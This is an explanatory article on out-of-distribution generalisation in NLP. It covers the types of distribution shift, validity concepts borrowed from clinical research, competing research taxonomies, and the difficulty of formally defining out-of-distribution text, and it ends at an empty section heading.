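# Out-of-distribution generalisation failures in NLP: how they are defined and whether they are external validity problems

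## What do "out of distribution" and "external validity" mean?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds software to handle human language. In NLP, an out-of-distribution failure is a fall in a model's performance on text that differs from the text it learned from. A "distribution" is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their correct labels occur in a given source of data. In the social and medical sciences, a study has external validity if its conclusion also holds for people and settings outside the study. Some NLP researchers now use this idea to explain out-of-distribution failures, but at least some of these failures may instead be caused by a fault in the original experiment.

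Sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative, provides a simple example. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) trained the language model RoBERTa on 10,000 film reviews from IMDb. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive texts it finds. A perfect F1 is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here because each dataset has as many positive texts as negative ones. The model scored 0.933 on IMDb reviews it had not seen, 0.829 on hotel reviews and 0.622 on tweets. Tweets are somewhat harder to classify, which explains only part of the drop, because the same model scored 0.856 on tweets when it was trained on other tweets.

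The film-review model scored 0.938 on Amazon product reviews, slightly better than on film reviews, so a change of subject matter does not always lower performance. Performance also depends on the direction of transfer, even though the difference between the two kinds of text is the same both ways. A model trained on tweets scored 0.819 on film reviews, while the film-review model scored only 0.622 on tweets. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports the same problem outside English, in Marathi, where a classifier with 84.9% accuracy on its own kind of text did worse on others.

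### Training sets, test sets and the i.i.d. assumption

To build a classifier of this sort, researchers take labelled texts and split them at random. They train the model on one part, the training set, and score it on the other, the held-out test set. Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, describes automatic essay marking, in which human graders mark a batch of essays, the software learns from some of them, and researchers compare its marks with the human marks on the rest.

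When a dataset is split at random, the training and test sets differ only by chance, so the test score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on more text from the same source. The estimate is also precise if the test set is large enough. For example, if a model gets 93% of 3,000 randomly drawn reviews right, its true accuracy on that source is very probably within one percentage point of 93%. This calculation can't be used to estimate the model's accuracy on text from a different source, such as tweets.

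The assumption behind this estimate is that the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution, and "independent" means that drawing one example does not affect which comes next. Write x for an input, y for its label and p(x,y) for the probability of meeting the two together. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the condition as

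p_train(x,y) = p_test(x,y)

and speak of a distribution shift whenever the two sides differ. While the condition holds, a model that makes few errors on a large enough training set can expect to make few on the test set. Once it fails, the model may do very badly. Yu and colleagues add that no model can cope with every possible shift, so a claim that a model is robust needs a statement of which shifts it is robust to.

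So "generalisation" has a narrow sense and a broad one. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, cite a common definition of the narrow sense, in which a model generalises if it does well on unseen data from the same distribution as its training data. The film-review classifier easily meets this definition, despite its trouble with tweets. In the broad sense, a model that does well on one dataset for a task also does well on other datasets for the same task. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* points out that researchers and practitioners expect, or at least hope, that models will do this.

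Modern language models usually learn in stages, so it is less clear which training data a test should be compared with. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large general collection of text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words, which requires no human labelling. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on data for a particular purpose, such as labelled film reviews. RoBERTa had already been pretrained when Harkare and colleagues fine-tuned it on IMDb, so their classifier had also learned from other text. When they call a test "out-of-domain", they are comparing it only with the fine-tuning data. Users can also skip fine-tuning and give a pretrained model written instructions for the task, perhaps with a few worked examples. There may then be no task-specific training set to compare the test with.

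Besides sentiment analysis, much of the research concerns natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences and must judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. If the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", then "A man is making music" follows, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" is neutral. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, notes that models trained on one NLI dataset tend to do poorly on others, even though the task is nominally the same.

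### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of breaking up the joint distribution:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y)

The vertical bar means "given". In the upper line, p(x) is how often a text occurs and p(y|x) is how likely each label is for that text. In the lower line, p(y) is how common each label is, and p(x|y) is how likely a text is among those with that label. Both lines describe the same data. They matter because a shift can change one factor without changing the other. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) base their definitions on this fact in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

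In covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), p(x), changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, sentences like "The zip broke after two days" are common in clothing reviews but rare in the film reviews used to train a classifier. The correct label is negative in both.

In prior shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Suppose the sentence "It was fine" makes up 2% of positive comments and 1% of negative ones. If the two labels are equally common, the sentence is positive two times in three. Now suppose a firm ships a faulty product and 80% of its comments become negative, while happy and unhappy customers write as they did before. Positive uses of the sentence now make up 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 of all comments, and negative uses make up 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The sentence is now negative two times in three, so a classifier that still labels it positive will usually be wrong.

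In concept shift, p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not, so the same words should now get a different label. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint when it describes software but praise when it describes mascara.

These categories can overlap. In the example of the faulty product, the probability that "It was fine" is positive fell from two thirds to one third, so p(y|x) changed as well, even though people still used the words in the same way. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the categories by cause and effect. They use "covariate shift" only for problems where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there has been fraud, and "prior shift" only for problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Text can fit either description. A reviewer's star rating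 reflects an opinion that existed before the review and produced its words, whereas a paid annotator chooses a label after reading the review.

Real changes of text also seldom involve only one kind of shift. Prior shift cannot explain the results of the experiment with film reviews and tweets, because Harkare and colleagues used balanced datasets, so p(y) was the same throughout. The mix of texts plainly changed, but we cannot tell from the F1 scores whether some phrases also carry a different sentiment on Twitter than in a film review. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* acknowledges this difficulty and, where the task stays the same, assumes covariate shift unless a study specifies otherwise.

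The term "label shift" has two incompatible meanings in this literature. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use it for a change in p(y), as does *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses it for a change in p(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained in 2012 that inconsistent terms made the literature hard to search. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) lists further synonyms for prior shift and credits the name "prior probability shift" to Storkey.

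| Term | What changes | What stays the same | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each text occurs | The label probabilities for a given text | Population drift |
| Prior shift | How common each label is | The texts typical of each label | Prior probability shift, target shift, label shift |
| Concept shift | The label probabilities for a given text | How often each text occurs | Concept drift, label shift |

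The confusion matters in practice because the remedies differ. Under prior shift, Lipton and colleagues' method can estimate the new label frequencies from unlabelled test data and use them to correct the classifier. This does not work under concept shift. If "it doesn't run" has changed from a complaint to praise, no amount of unlabelled text will reveal the change, and someone has to supply new labels.

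All of these definitions require specifying the distribution of the training text, which is hard to do for language. Elangovan and colleagues observe that NLP has no agreed formal definition of out-of-distribution text.

### Internal, external and construct validity

The vocabulary of validity comes from research on people. Anglin takes it from a standard textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, which defines validity as "the approximate truth of an inference". On this view, validity is a property of a conclusion, so the same test score can support one conclusion but not another. The textbook distinguishes four types of validity. Statistical validity concerns whether the numbers are precise and unbiased enough to support the conclusion. The other three bear more directly on what happens when a model is given new text.

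A study has internal validity if it supports its conclusion within its own setting. In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. If the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a clear difference in recovery must be due to the drug. If doctors had instead given the drug to their healthier patients, an equally large difference would not show that the drug worked, because those patients might have recovered better anyway.

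Elangovan and colleagues apply this to NLP by treating what a model has learned about language as the cause and its test score as the effect. They imagine a researcher who collects 500 customer emails from each of two organisations. Organisation A gives better service, and its emails happen to contain the marker "FROM-ORG-A". A deep learning model gets over 90% of the emails right by relying on the marker, while a simpler model that relies on words such as "great" and "mediocre" gets 75%. The researcher concludes that the deep learning model is better at sentiment analysis. Although the scores are calculated correctly, this conclusion is wrong even for these emails. To claim internal validity, a researcher has to rule out such shortcuts, along with more ordinary errors such as test examples leaking into the training set.

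External validity is whether a conclusion holds for populations, settings or tasks outside the study. A drug that works for middle-aged patients in a teaching hospital may work less well for frail patients in a rural clinic, even if the trial had no flaws. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual list of what can vary: persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Clinical researchers also use the term "transportability", which means that a result carries over to a wider or different population.

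For a language model, the corresponding step is to name the target population, the texts and uses to which the result should apply, and to show that the test data represent it. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has correctly learned to associate "good" with positive sentiment but cannot interpret "heartwarming" because it does not know the word. They also insist that the order of questions matters for models as it does for drugs. Until a trial has shown that a drug helps the patients in the trial, there is little point in asking whom else it would help.

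Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability or quality it is said to measure. Anglin's example is teaching quality, which researchers often measure by having observers fill in a scoring rubric. The scores might reflect a quiet classroom rather than good teaching. If software learns to predict those scores, researchers have to show both that the scores capture good teaching and that the predictions preserve what the scores captured. They need similar evidence before describing a high score on an NLI dataset as a measure of reasoning.

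Researchers define these types of validity differently. Elangovan and colleagues treat a model's reliance on an irrelevant marker as a problem of internal validity. Anglin uses internal validity only for claims about causes, such as whether a new teaching method raised essay marks, and treats the match between a grader's predictions and real writing quality as a matter of construct validity. They would probably agree that the email classifier is defective, but they would assign the defect to different types of validity.

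### A limited result or an unsound one?

An older experiment with film reviews shows how hard it can be to tell these problems apart. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) describes a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Trained on a tenth of a collection of film reviews, it labelled the rest with 75.7% accuracy, averaged over 100 trials. Actors' names were among the words it relied on most. An actor's name can be a real clue within such a collection, if the actor's films got good reviews, but it is useless for judging the tone of a newspaper article. One could say that the classifier worked within a narrow range, or that it had never detected sentiment and other text merely exposed this.

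Harkare and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa similarly relies on words peculiar to its training domain, but their evidence is mixed. They measured how much the model's reliance on particular words changed between domains, and none of the three versions of this measure tracked the size of the drop in performance (the highest correlation was 0.21). The film-review model's excellent score on Amazon products also suggests that it had learned a good deal about sentiment beyond films. Yet it did badly on tweets, and the label "out of distribution" does not explain why. When a model fails on new text, the label also leaves open whether the original result was sound but limited or unsound from the start.

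## How do taxonomies sort distribution shifts in language tasks?

Several groups have proposed taxonomies for studies of distribution shift in language. The most detailed appears in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, which Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues released as a preprint in 2022 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. They describe each experiment on five axes: why the researchers ran it, what type of generalisation they tested, how the probabilities changed, where the difference in the data came from, and at what stage of training and testing it arose. Two other surveys from 2023 use simpler schemes, and the three sometimes classify the same experiment differently.

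### Motivations and types of generalisation

Hupkes and colleagues distinguish four motivations for studying generalisation. Researchers with a practical motivation want to know where they can use a model, for example whether a translation system trained on edited text can handle internet posts. Those with a cognitive motivation compare models with people, or use models to form hypotheses about how people learn language. Those with an intrinsic motivation want to know whether a model learned the task in the way its developers intended. Those motivated by fairness ask, for example, whether a model works for speakers of a minority dialect.

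A study's motivation affects what researchers conclude from a failure. Those with an intrinsic motivation treat a failure on new data as proof that the model never learned the task, despite its good earlier scores. A company choosing software might conclude only that the model is unsuitable for a certain kind of text.

The axis for type of generalisation has six values. Compositional generalisation is the ability to recombine familiar elements. For example, a model that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice". Structural generalisation concerns grammatical form rather than meaning. To test it, researchers may remove a construction from the training text and check whether the model can still handle it, or ask for the plural of an invented word such as "wug". Large language models' results on invented words are hard to interpret, because outsiders often cannot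 check whether the words were in the training data.

Cross-task generalisation is the ability of one model to adapt to several tasks. Researchers used to test it by training a model on several tasks together to see whether learning one helped with another. Later they pretrained a general model and fine-tuned it for each task, and more recently they have often just given the model written instructions. In a typical test of cross-lingual generalisation, researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on labelled English text and test it in other languages. One such model, Multilingual BERT, transferred well between scripts but did systematically worse between languages with different word orders, such as English and Japanese.

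Cross-domain generalisation covers changes of topic, genre or style, and Hupkes and colleagues also relate it to changes over time. They concede that "domain" has no precise definition. They use "robustness" to mean the ability to learn a solution that does not depend on spurious correlations in the training data. In some NLI datasets, for example, negation is so common in contradictions that a model can guess many labels from the second sentence alone. Toxicity classifiers have given high scores to "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" is common in toxic comments.

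These types can overlap because some refer to an ability and others to a difference between datasets. For example, multilingual BERT's trouble with Japanese appeared in a cross-lingual test but concerns grammatical structure. Hupkes and colleagues nevertheless gave each experiment in their review a single type.

### Covariate, label and full shift

On the statistical axis, Hupkes and colleagues use "covariate shift" in the standard way, but they use "label shift" to mean concept shift. They call a change in both p(x) and p(y|x) "full shift".

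They have no category for prior shift, so the earlier example of the faulty product would count as a full shift. When negative comments rose from 50% to 80%, p(y|x) changed for the sentence "It was fine". Its share of all comments, p(x), also changed, from 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.5% to 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 1.2%. Customers still use the words as they did before, but a researcher who saw only that category would not know that re-estimating the label frequencies might repair the classifier.

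Researchers seldom test a model directly under label shift, because if the same input has one label in training and another in testing, it is unclear what the model should have answered. One solution is to add the missing context to the input. For example, changing "It doesn't run" to "Mascara review: it doesn't run" removes the ambiguity. Reviews that use the phrase in different senses are then different inputs, so the label shift becomes a covariate shift, or no shift at all if the training data included both kinds of review. Instructions to a language model work similarly when they state which task to perform.

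### Assumed and multiple shifts

Two further categories hold experiments that do not fit these definitions. One, which Hupkes and colleagues call "multiple shifts", is for experiments with changes between more than two distributions. For example, researchers might pretrain several models on web text, fine-tune them on news and test them on medical records, to see which pretraining method works best. The category groups all such experiments together, whatever the combination of shifts, but Hupkes and colleagues also offer a form called an evaluation card, on which researchers can record each shift separately.

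"Assumed shift" is for studies whose authors say they are testing generalisation but do not establish how the test data differ from the training data. Some consider the difference obvious from what linguists know. Others cannot inspect the training data, as with several tasks in BIG-bench, a collection its creators designed to measure generalisation in models whose training data are not public. Still others have the data but publish no extensive analysis of it. The taxonomy's project website, GenBench, describes the label as "hopefully temporarily" necessary.

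A study can avoid this label without measuring anything. Hupkes and colleagues also accept a shift if the assumption behind it is well grounded in earlier literature. For example, they note that researchers commonly treat a change of domain as a covariate shift. The code "covariate" may therefore record a convention, and often no one has checked whether people in the two domains would give the same text the same label.

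### Where a shift comes from and where it occurs

To describe the source of a shift, Hupkes and colleagues imagine a base distribution that covers all the data in an experiment. Each example has some property τ, such as its length, and a rule f decides from τ which part of the experiment the example belongs to:

p_train(x,y) = p_base(x,y | f_train(τ) = true)

p_test(x,y) = p_base(x,y | f_test(τ) = true)

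If τ is length, f_train might accept sentences of up to 20 words and f_test only longer ones. The four sources of shift differ in how much the researcher controls the texts and the rule that divides them into training and test sets. In naturally occurring shifts, such as the shift between film reviews and tweets, the researcher controls neither. A researcher who divides an existing collection by sentence length controls only the rule. In a generated shift, one side is natural and the researcher constructs the other, usually the test set. With fully generated data, the researcher controls everything, which makes it easier to identify the cause of a failure but harder to say whether it would also occur in ordinary text.

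The last axis, which they call the locus, records which stages the shift falls between. It may fall between training and test data or, for a pretrained model, between fine-tuning and test data, as when Harkare and colleagues tested their film-review classifier on tweets. A pretrain–train locus means that the fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data, while the final test uses a random split. A pretrain–test locus usually means that researchers test a pretrained model without further training, for example by prompting it. Experiments that examine shifts at several stages have multiple loci.

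### What researchers have tested most and least

The preprint covers 619 experiments in 449 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. Hupkes and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for forms of the word "generalise", then removed papers that used only random splits or that combined text with images or sound. One author coded each paper, another checked the codes, and a third helped if they could not agree. According to GenBench, the journal version covers over 700 experiments, but the figures below are from the preprint.

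Practical motivations were by far the most common, and only 3% of the experiments had a fairness motivation. Cross-domain generalisation was the most common type, tested in over 30% of the experiments, and structural and cross-lingual generalisation were the rarest. The great majority considered covariate shift. Almost half used naturally occurring shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. Most looked for a shift only between training or fine-tuning data and test data.

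Some of these proportions may reflect the search method. Cross-lingual studies often use the term "transfer" instead of "generalisation", so the search would have missed some of them. Hupkes and colleagues think the shortage of such studies is still partly real, because the field concentrates on English.

Hupkes and colleagues also found that some experiments seemed poorly matched to their purpose. Over 20% of those with a practical motivation used artificially split or fully generated data, and very few studies checked whether results on such data predict results on natural text. Assumed shifts had become more common over the preceding five years, which they attribute to very large training collections, many of which are not public. These shifts occurred mostly where researchers tested a pretrained model directly.

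### One study on all five axes

HANS, a challenge set for NLI that McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, shows how the coding works. They used templates to write pairs of sentences that share most of their words, including many in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. A pair of this kind would be "The judge thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the judge". A model that has learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other will get this pair wrong.

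| Axis | Code for HANS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Intrinsic | The authors wanted to know whether models infer meaning or rely on shared words |
| Type of generalisation | Robustness | The test targets a spurious correlation in the training data |
| Type of shift | Covariate | The mix of sentence pairs changes, but the meaning of each pair still settles its label |
| Source | Generated shift | The training data are an existing NLI dataset, and the test data come from templates |
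| Locus | Fine-tuning to test | This applies to pretrained models such as BERT; a model without pretraining would have a train–test locus |

Hupkes and colleagues cite HANS as an example of robustness, covariate shift and a generated shift, but the motivation and locus are inferences from the study's design. Someone planning to use an NLI model in a product could run the same test for a practical reason, and only the motivation would change.

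### Three lines of research under one definition

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, start from three groups of researchers who had largely worked separately. The first studies adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand small changes intended to mislead it. The second studies domain generalisation, and the third studies dataset biases, their term for spurious correlations in training data. Li and colleagues treat all three as research on covariate shift. They also mention "label distribution shift", by which they mean a change in p(y), but this differs from what Hupkes and colleagues call "label shift".

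Their argument depends on dividing the features of a text into those that are relevant to the task and those that are not. A feature is relevant if its frequency depends on the true label, as the frequency of "excellent" does in sentiment analysis. Some irrelevant features nevertheless predict the label in a particular training set, and Li and colleagues call these biased features. Writing g for the generally useful features and b for the biased ones, they express the training distribution as

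p(x) = Σ_y p(g|y) p(b|y) p(y)

where Σ_y means adding up over all the labels. The formula assumes that g and b are independent once the label is known. A dataset bias is then a pattern in p(b|y) that does not hold elsewhere. If researchers build a test set without it, p(b|y) changes, and p(x) usually changes too.

This is strictly a covariate shift only if the texts are clear enough to settle their labels. Suppose that half the pairs in an NLI dataset are contradictions, and that "never" appears in 20% of the contradictions but only 5% of the other pairs. Among training pairs that contain "never" and whose other features give no evidence for either label, four in five are contradictions. In a test set where "never" is equally common in both groups, only half of such pairs are contradictions, so p(y|x) has changed. It does not change if the meaning of the sentences settles the label, as it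 does for most of the pairs that researchers write for such tests.

The methods of testing also differ. Researchers who study domains usually take existing collections of text, while those who study dataset biases write new examples or filter out those that a simple model can solve. Both can score any model on the same test set. An adversarial attack, by contrast, targets a particular model. An attacker might misspell words, substitute synonyms or append a meaningless phrase until the model makes a mistake, and researchers then report how often the attack succeeds and how many queries it needs. The resulting distribution of texts depends on the model under attack, although researchers can save the texts and test other models on them.

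### Shifts in data and shifts in features

Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) use two broad headings in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*. Under "data" they put differences that exist regardless of the model, such as the change in vocabulary between technology and biology articles. Under "features" they put problems with what a model has learned. In "I like this movie", a sentiment classifier should rely on "like", and one that relies on "movie" has learned a shortcut. A model can also answer a question about when something happened by picking the only date in the passage, without working out what the date refers to.

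This distinction resembles the one between a sound but limited result and an unsound one. If a classifier can classify sentiment in film reviews but lacks the vocabulary for tweets, its failure on tweets comes from the change in data. A classifier that associates "movie" with praise was already flawed before the data changed. The two problems often occur together, however, because a shortcut may cause no visible harm until the data change. To decide which was responsible for a particular failure, researchers would need evidence about what the model relies on, which the taxonomy headings do not provide.

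The preprint *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) puts compositional generalisation under features, but the published version, which appeared within a year, puts it under data. Either choice is defensible. A phrase such as "jump twice" is a new combination in the test data, which fits the data heading, but a model may fail on it because it memorised whole phrases, which is a reason to class the failure under features.

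### Where the taxonomies disagree

| Kind of shift | Hupkes and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Cross-domain generalisation, usually with covariate shift | Natural domain shift, a form of covariate shift | Data |
| Language | Cross-lingual generalisation, with full shift or covariate shift | Not one of the three lines of research | No separate heading; the preprint lists multilingual translation under data |
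| Task | Cross-task generalisation, often with label shift | Not one of the three lines of research | Data |
| Adversarial | No type of its own; one way to generate test data | Adversarial robustness, a form of covariate shift | Data, for examples that people write |

Hupkes and colleagues classify changes of language inconsistently. In the main text they give new language pairs as an example of full shift, but when they explain a sample evaluation card they call a change of language a covariate shift. Either classification can be reasonable, depending on the task. In sentiment analysis, the labels are still "positive" and "negative" when the reviews are in Japanese, so one can assume that only the inputs have changed. In translation, a new target language also changes the correct output.

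The disagreement about adversarial data is deeper, because "adversarial" has different meanings in the two taxonomies. Li and colleagues use it mainly for automatic changes that don't alter the correct label. Yang and colleagues include contrast sets, in which people make small edits to existing examples, often to change the correct label. Li and colleagues cite some of the same work on contrast sets but classify it under dataset bias. A claim that a model is "robust to adversarial data" could therefore refer to misspelt reviews or to reviews that someone has rewritten to reverse the verdict.

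Taxonomies also disagree about where HANS belongs. Hupkes and colleagues classify it as a test of robustness, while Li and colleagues classify it as a test of dataset bias. In their preprint, Yang and colleagues list it among problems of data, but they also cite the HANS study as evidence that models learn spurious features and as a case where the set of labels varies, since HANS has two labels and the usual training data have three.

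### Other ways of dividing the field

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) surveys machine learning in general and distinguishes only two types of shift, covariate and semantic. Semantic shift is any change in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) also changes, so it combines the "label" and "full" shifts of Hupkes and colleagues. The main example is a classifier trained only on dogs and cats that is then shown a fox. This suggests that a model should still name a familiar category in an unfamiliar form, but decline to answer when the category is new. In NLP, a program that sorts customer emails into "billing" and "delivery" should recognise a billing complaint full of slang and set aside a job application.

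For NLI alone, *Logic, inference, understanding* separates linguistic generalisation (coping with unfamiliar wording) from inferential generalisation (learning how inference itself behaves). A model might handle new vocabulary well and still break the rule that if B follows from A and C follows from B, then C follows from A. The paper treats this distinction as independent of whether the test sentences come from the same dataset as the training data, whereas a code such as "cross-domain" mainly records where the sentences came from.

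### Describing experiments and classifying texts

All these schemes sort experiments or research topics, and none provides a workable test of whether a particular text is out of distribution. For example, "Loved every minute" could come from a film review or a tweet, and knowing that an experiment was cross-domain does not settle which distribution the sentence belongs to. Yang and colleagues formally define an out-of-distribution sample but acknowledge that the field has no standard definition.

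Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually impossible to estimate the true difference between two natural distributions, and that some people would say training and test sets almost always differ. They aimed to draw useful distinctions between studies. For the same reason, GenBench does not code covariate shift between pretraining and fine-tuning. Its website says there "probably is" always such a shift, and a label that applied to every study would not help anyone tell them apart.

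The codes also leave out the size of a shift, which Hupkes and colleagues would like a future version to capture. The film-review classifier did very well on Amazon reviews and badly on tweets, yet both tests would receive the same code on every axis: practical, cross-domain, covariate, naturally occurring, and fine-tuning to test.

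## Why is there no agreed formal definition of out-of-distribution text?

Researchers have defined out-of-distribution (OOD) text in at least six ways. Some of the definitions cover almost every text, some cover almost none, and others depend on choices that different people make differently. One sentence is enough to show the disagreement. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned from film reviews, and a user gives it this sentence from a restaurant review:

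"The beer was cold and the service was quick."

The sentence is praise, and all of its words also occur in film reviews. But "cold" is usually a criticism when it describes a film, so the classifier might get the sentence wrong.

### Any difference between distributions

Yang and colleagues start from the broadest definition, under which test data are OOD whenever

p_train(x,y) ≠ p_test(x,y)

As with "Loved every minute", whether the sentence about the beer is OOD depends on where it came from. It is OOD if it comes from a restaurant review, because film reviews and restaurant reviews have different distributions, but it would be in-distribution if a film critic wrote the same words about the bar at a cinema.

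The definition also includes too much. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) took five genres from the NLI dataset MNLI, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. For each pair of genres, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart by their words alone. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random text from each genre in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. Across the 20 pairings of training and test genre, the scores ran from 92.7% to 99.4%, so even genres within one dataset differ enough in their words for a simple classifier to separate them.

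Yet an NLI model trained on one genre did better on the new genre than on its own in seven of the 20 cases. The model trained on articles from the magazine *Slate* did better on all four other genres than on *Slate*. If any difference from the training data makes text out-of-distribution, the label does little to predict whether a model will fail.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, also criticise this definition. They worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They separate four meanings of the term. For the film-review classifier, examples might be film reviews with added spelling mistakes (a transformed distribution), restaurant reviews (related), any text that is not a film review (complement) and sentences that a program builds from templates (synthetic). A model could cope well with the spelling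 mistakes and badly with the program's sentences. Farquhar and Gal therefore provide a template for researchers to state the scope of the shift they have considered. This makes a study's claims clearer, but it doesn't settle whether the sentence about the beer, taken alone, is OOD.

### Outside the support of the training data

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with a probability above zero. On a much stricter definition, a text x is OOD only if

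p_train(x) = 0

Yang and colleagues adopt a version of this for text classification. They require an OOD document to come from a "significantly different" distribution, and they assume that the vocabulary or language of such a distribution lies outside the support of the original one. A Japanese review would then be OOD for a classifier trained on English. The sentence about the beer would not be OOD, because film reviews contain all of its words. A tweet made up of words found in film reviews would not be OOD either, although the film-review classifier described earlier did badly on tweets.

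One could apply the condition to whole sentences instead of words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^36 possible sequences of nine words, the length of the example. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the sentences in any collection. If the support is only the set of training sentences, the example is OOD, and so is almost every film review in a random held-out test set. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion about images, that only the training data are unambiguously in-distribution.

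Estimating the support with a language model gives the opposite result. A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

p(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2|x_1) × … × p(x_T|x_1, …, x_T−1)

Here T is the number of words. The last step of the calculation gives every word in the model's vocabulary a nonzero probability, so the product is never zero. The support therefore includes every string of words from that vocabulary, even a random one.

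The definition works better in artificial settings, where researchers decide what the training data contain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of four letters and rules for changing them. One rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. A test is in-distribution if training included the same combination of rules, partially OOD if training included only part of the combination, and OOD if it included none of it. No one can list the rules behind ordinary English in this way. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) calls a mathematical characterisation of OOD data for natural language still "elusive".

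### Low probability

The obvious repair is to replace zero with a small threshold, ε, and treat a text as OOD if

p_train(x) < ε

Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. If each word has a probability of about 1 in 100, a nine-word sentence has a probability of 10^−18 and a 200-word film review has a probability of 10^−400. The sentence about the beer would then seem far more typical of film reviews than most film reviews do. Arora and colleagues trained a language model on IMDb reviews, which are about a paragraph long, and used it to detect single sentences from another collection. The AUROC was close to zero because the model gave nearly every short sentence a higher probability than nearly every full review.

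Averaging over the words removes the effect of length, but a more basic problem remains. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, illustrate it with numbers instead of text. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow a narrower one with mean 0 and variance ε², where ε is now a small number that sets the width. For a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly, the average log density is

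−½ log 2π − ½ for the training data

−½ log 2π − ½ε² for the OOD data

With ε = 0.1, these are −1.42 and −0.92. The OOD data score higher because they cluster at the peak of the training curve. Zhang and Wischik add that in many dimensions almost all samples lie far from the peak, in a thin shell around it.

A biased coin shows the same effect in sequences, which are closer to text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet we would be astonished to see 100 heads, whereas we would expect to see about 60. A detector that looked for low probability would accept the 100 heads. Similarly, once a phrase has occurred several times in a text, language models assign a high probability to another occurrence, so a repetitive text that no reviewer would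 write can receive a very high probability.

Some researchers have therefore proposed looking for atypical texts instead of improbable ones, but a text can be typical in one respect and not in another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a point at the centre of a high-dimensional bell curve is very unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its coordinates. Similarly, the sentence about the beer has an ordinary length and grammar for a review but an unusual topic for a film review. Someone has to decide which of these properties matters, and Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that the definition of OOD is "ultimately user-defined".

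### Comparing two named sources

Zhang and Wischik argue that the right quantity is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a text is under two named distributions:

LR = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other test of which source a text came from misses fewer OOD texts at the same rate of false alarms. If a share α of incoming texts comes from the second source, the probability that a given text came from there is

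p(out|x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α × LR))

Suppose 10% of the texts sent to the film-review classifier are restaurant reviews, and the sentence about the beer is 50 times as probable in a restaurant review as in a film review. The formula gives an 85% probability that the sentence came from a restaurant review and is therefore OOD. If that 10% were instead tweets on all subjects, in which the sentence is only twice as probable as in film reviews, the probability that it is OOD would fall to 18%, although neither the sentence nor the training data would have changed.

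Text therefore can't be classified as OOD or not until someone specifies the alternative source. The low-probability rule also assumes an alternative, but leaves it implicit. Zhang and Wischik note that the rule is equivalent to a likelihood ratio in which p_out is constant. For text of a given length, this means an alternative source that produces every string equally often, which almost no real source of text resembles.

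### Background and semantic features

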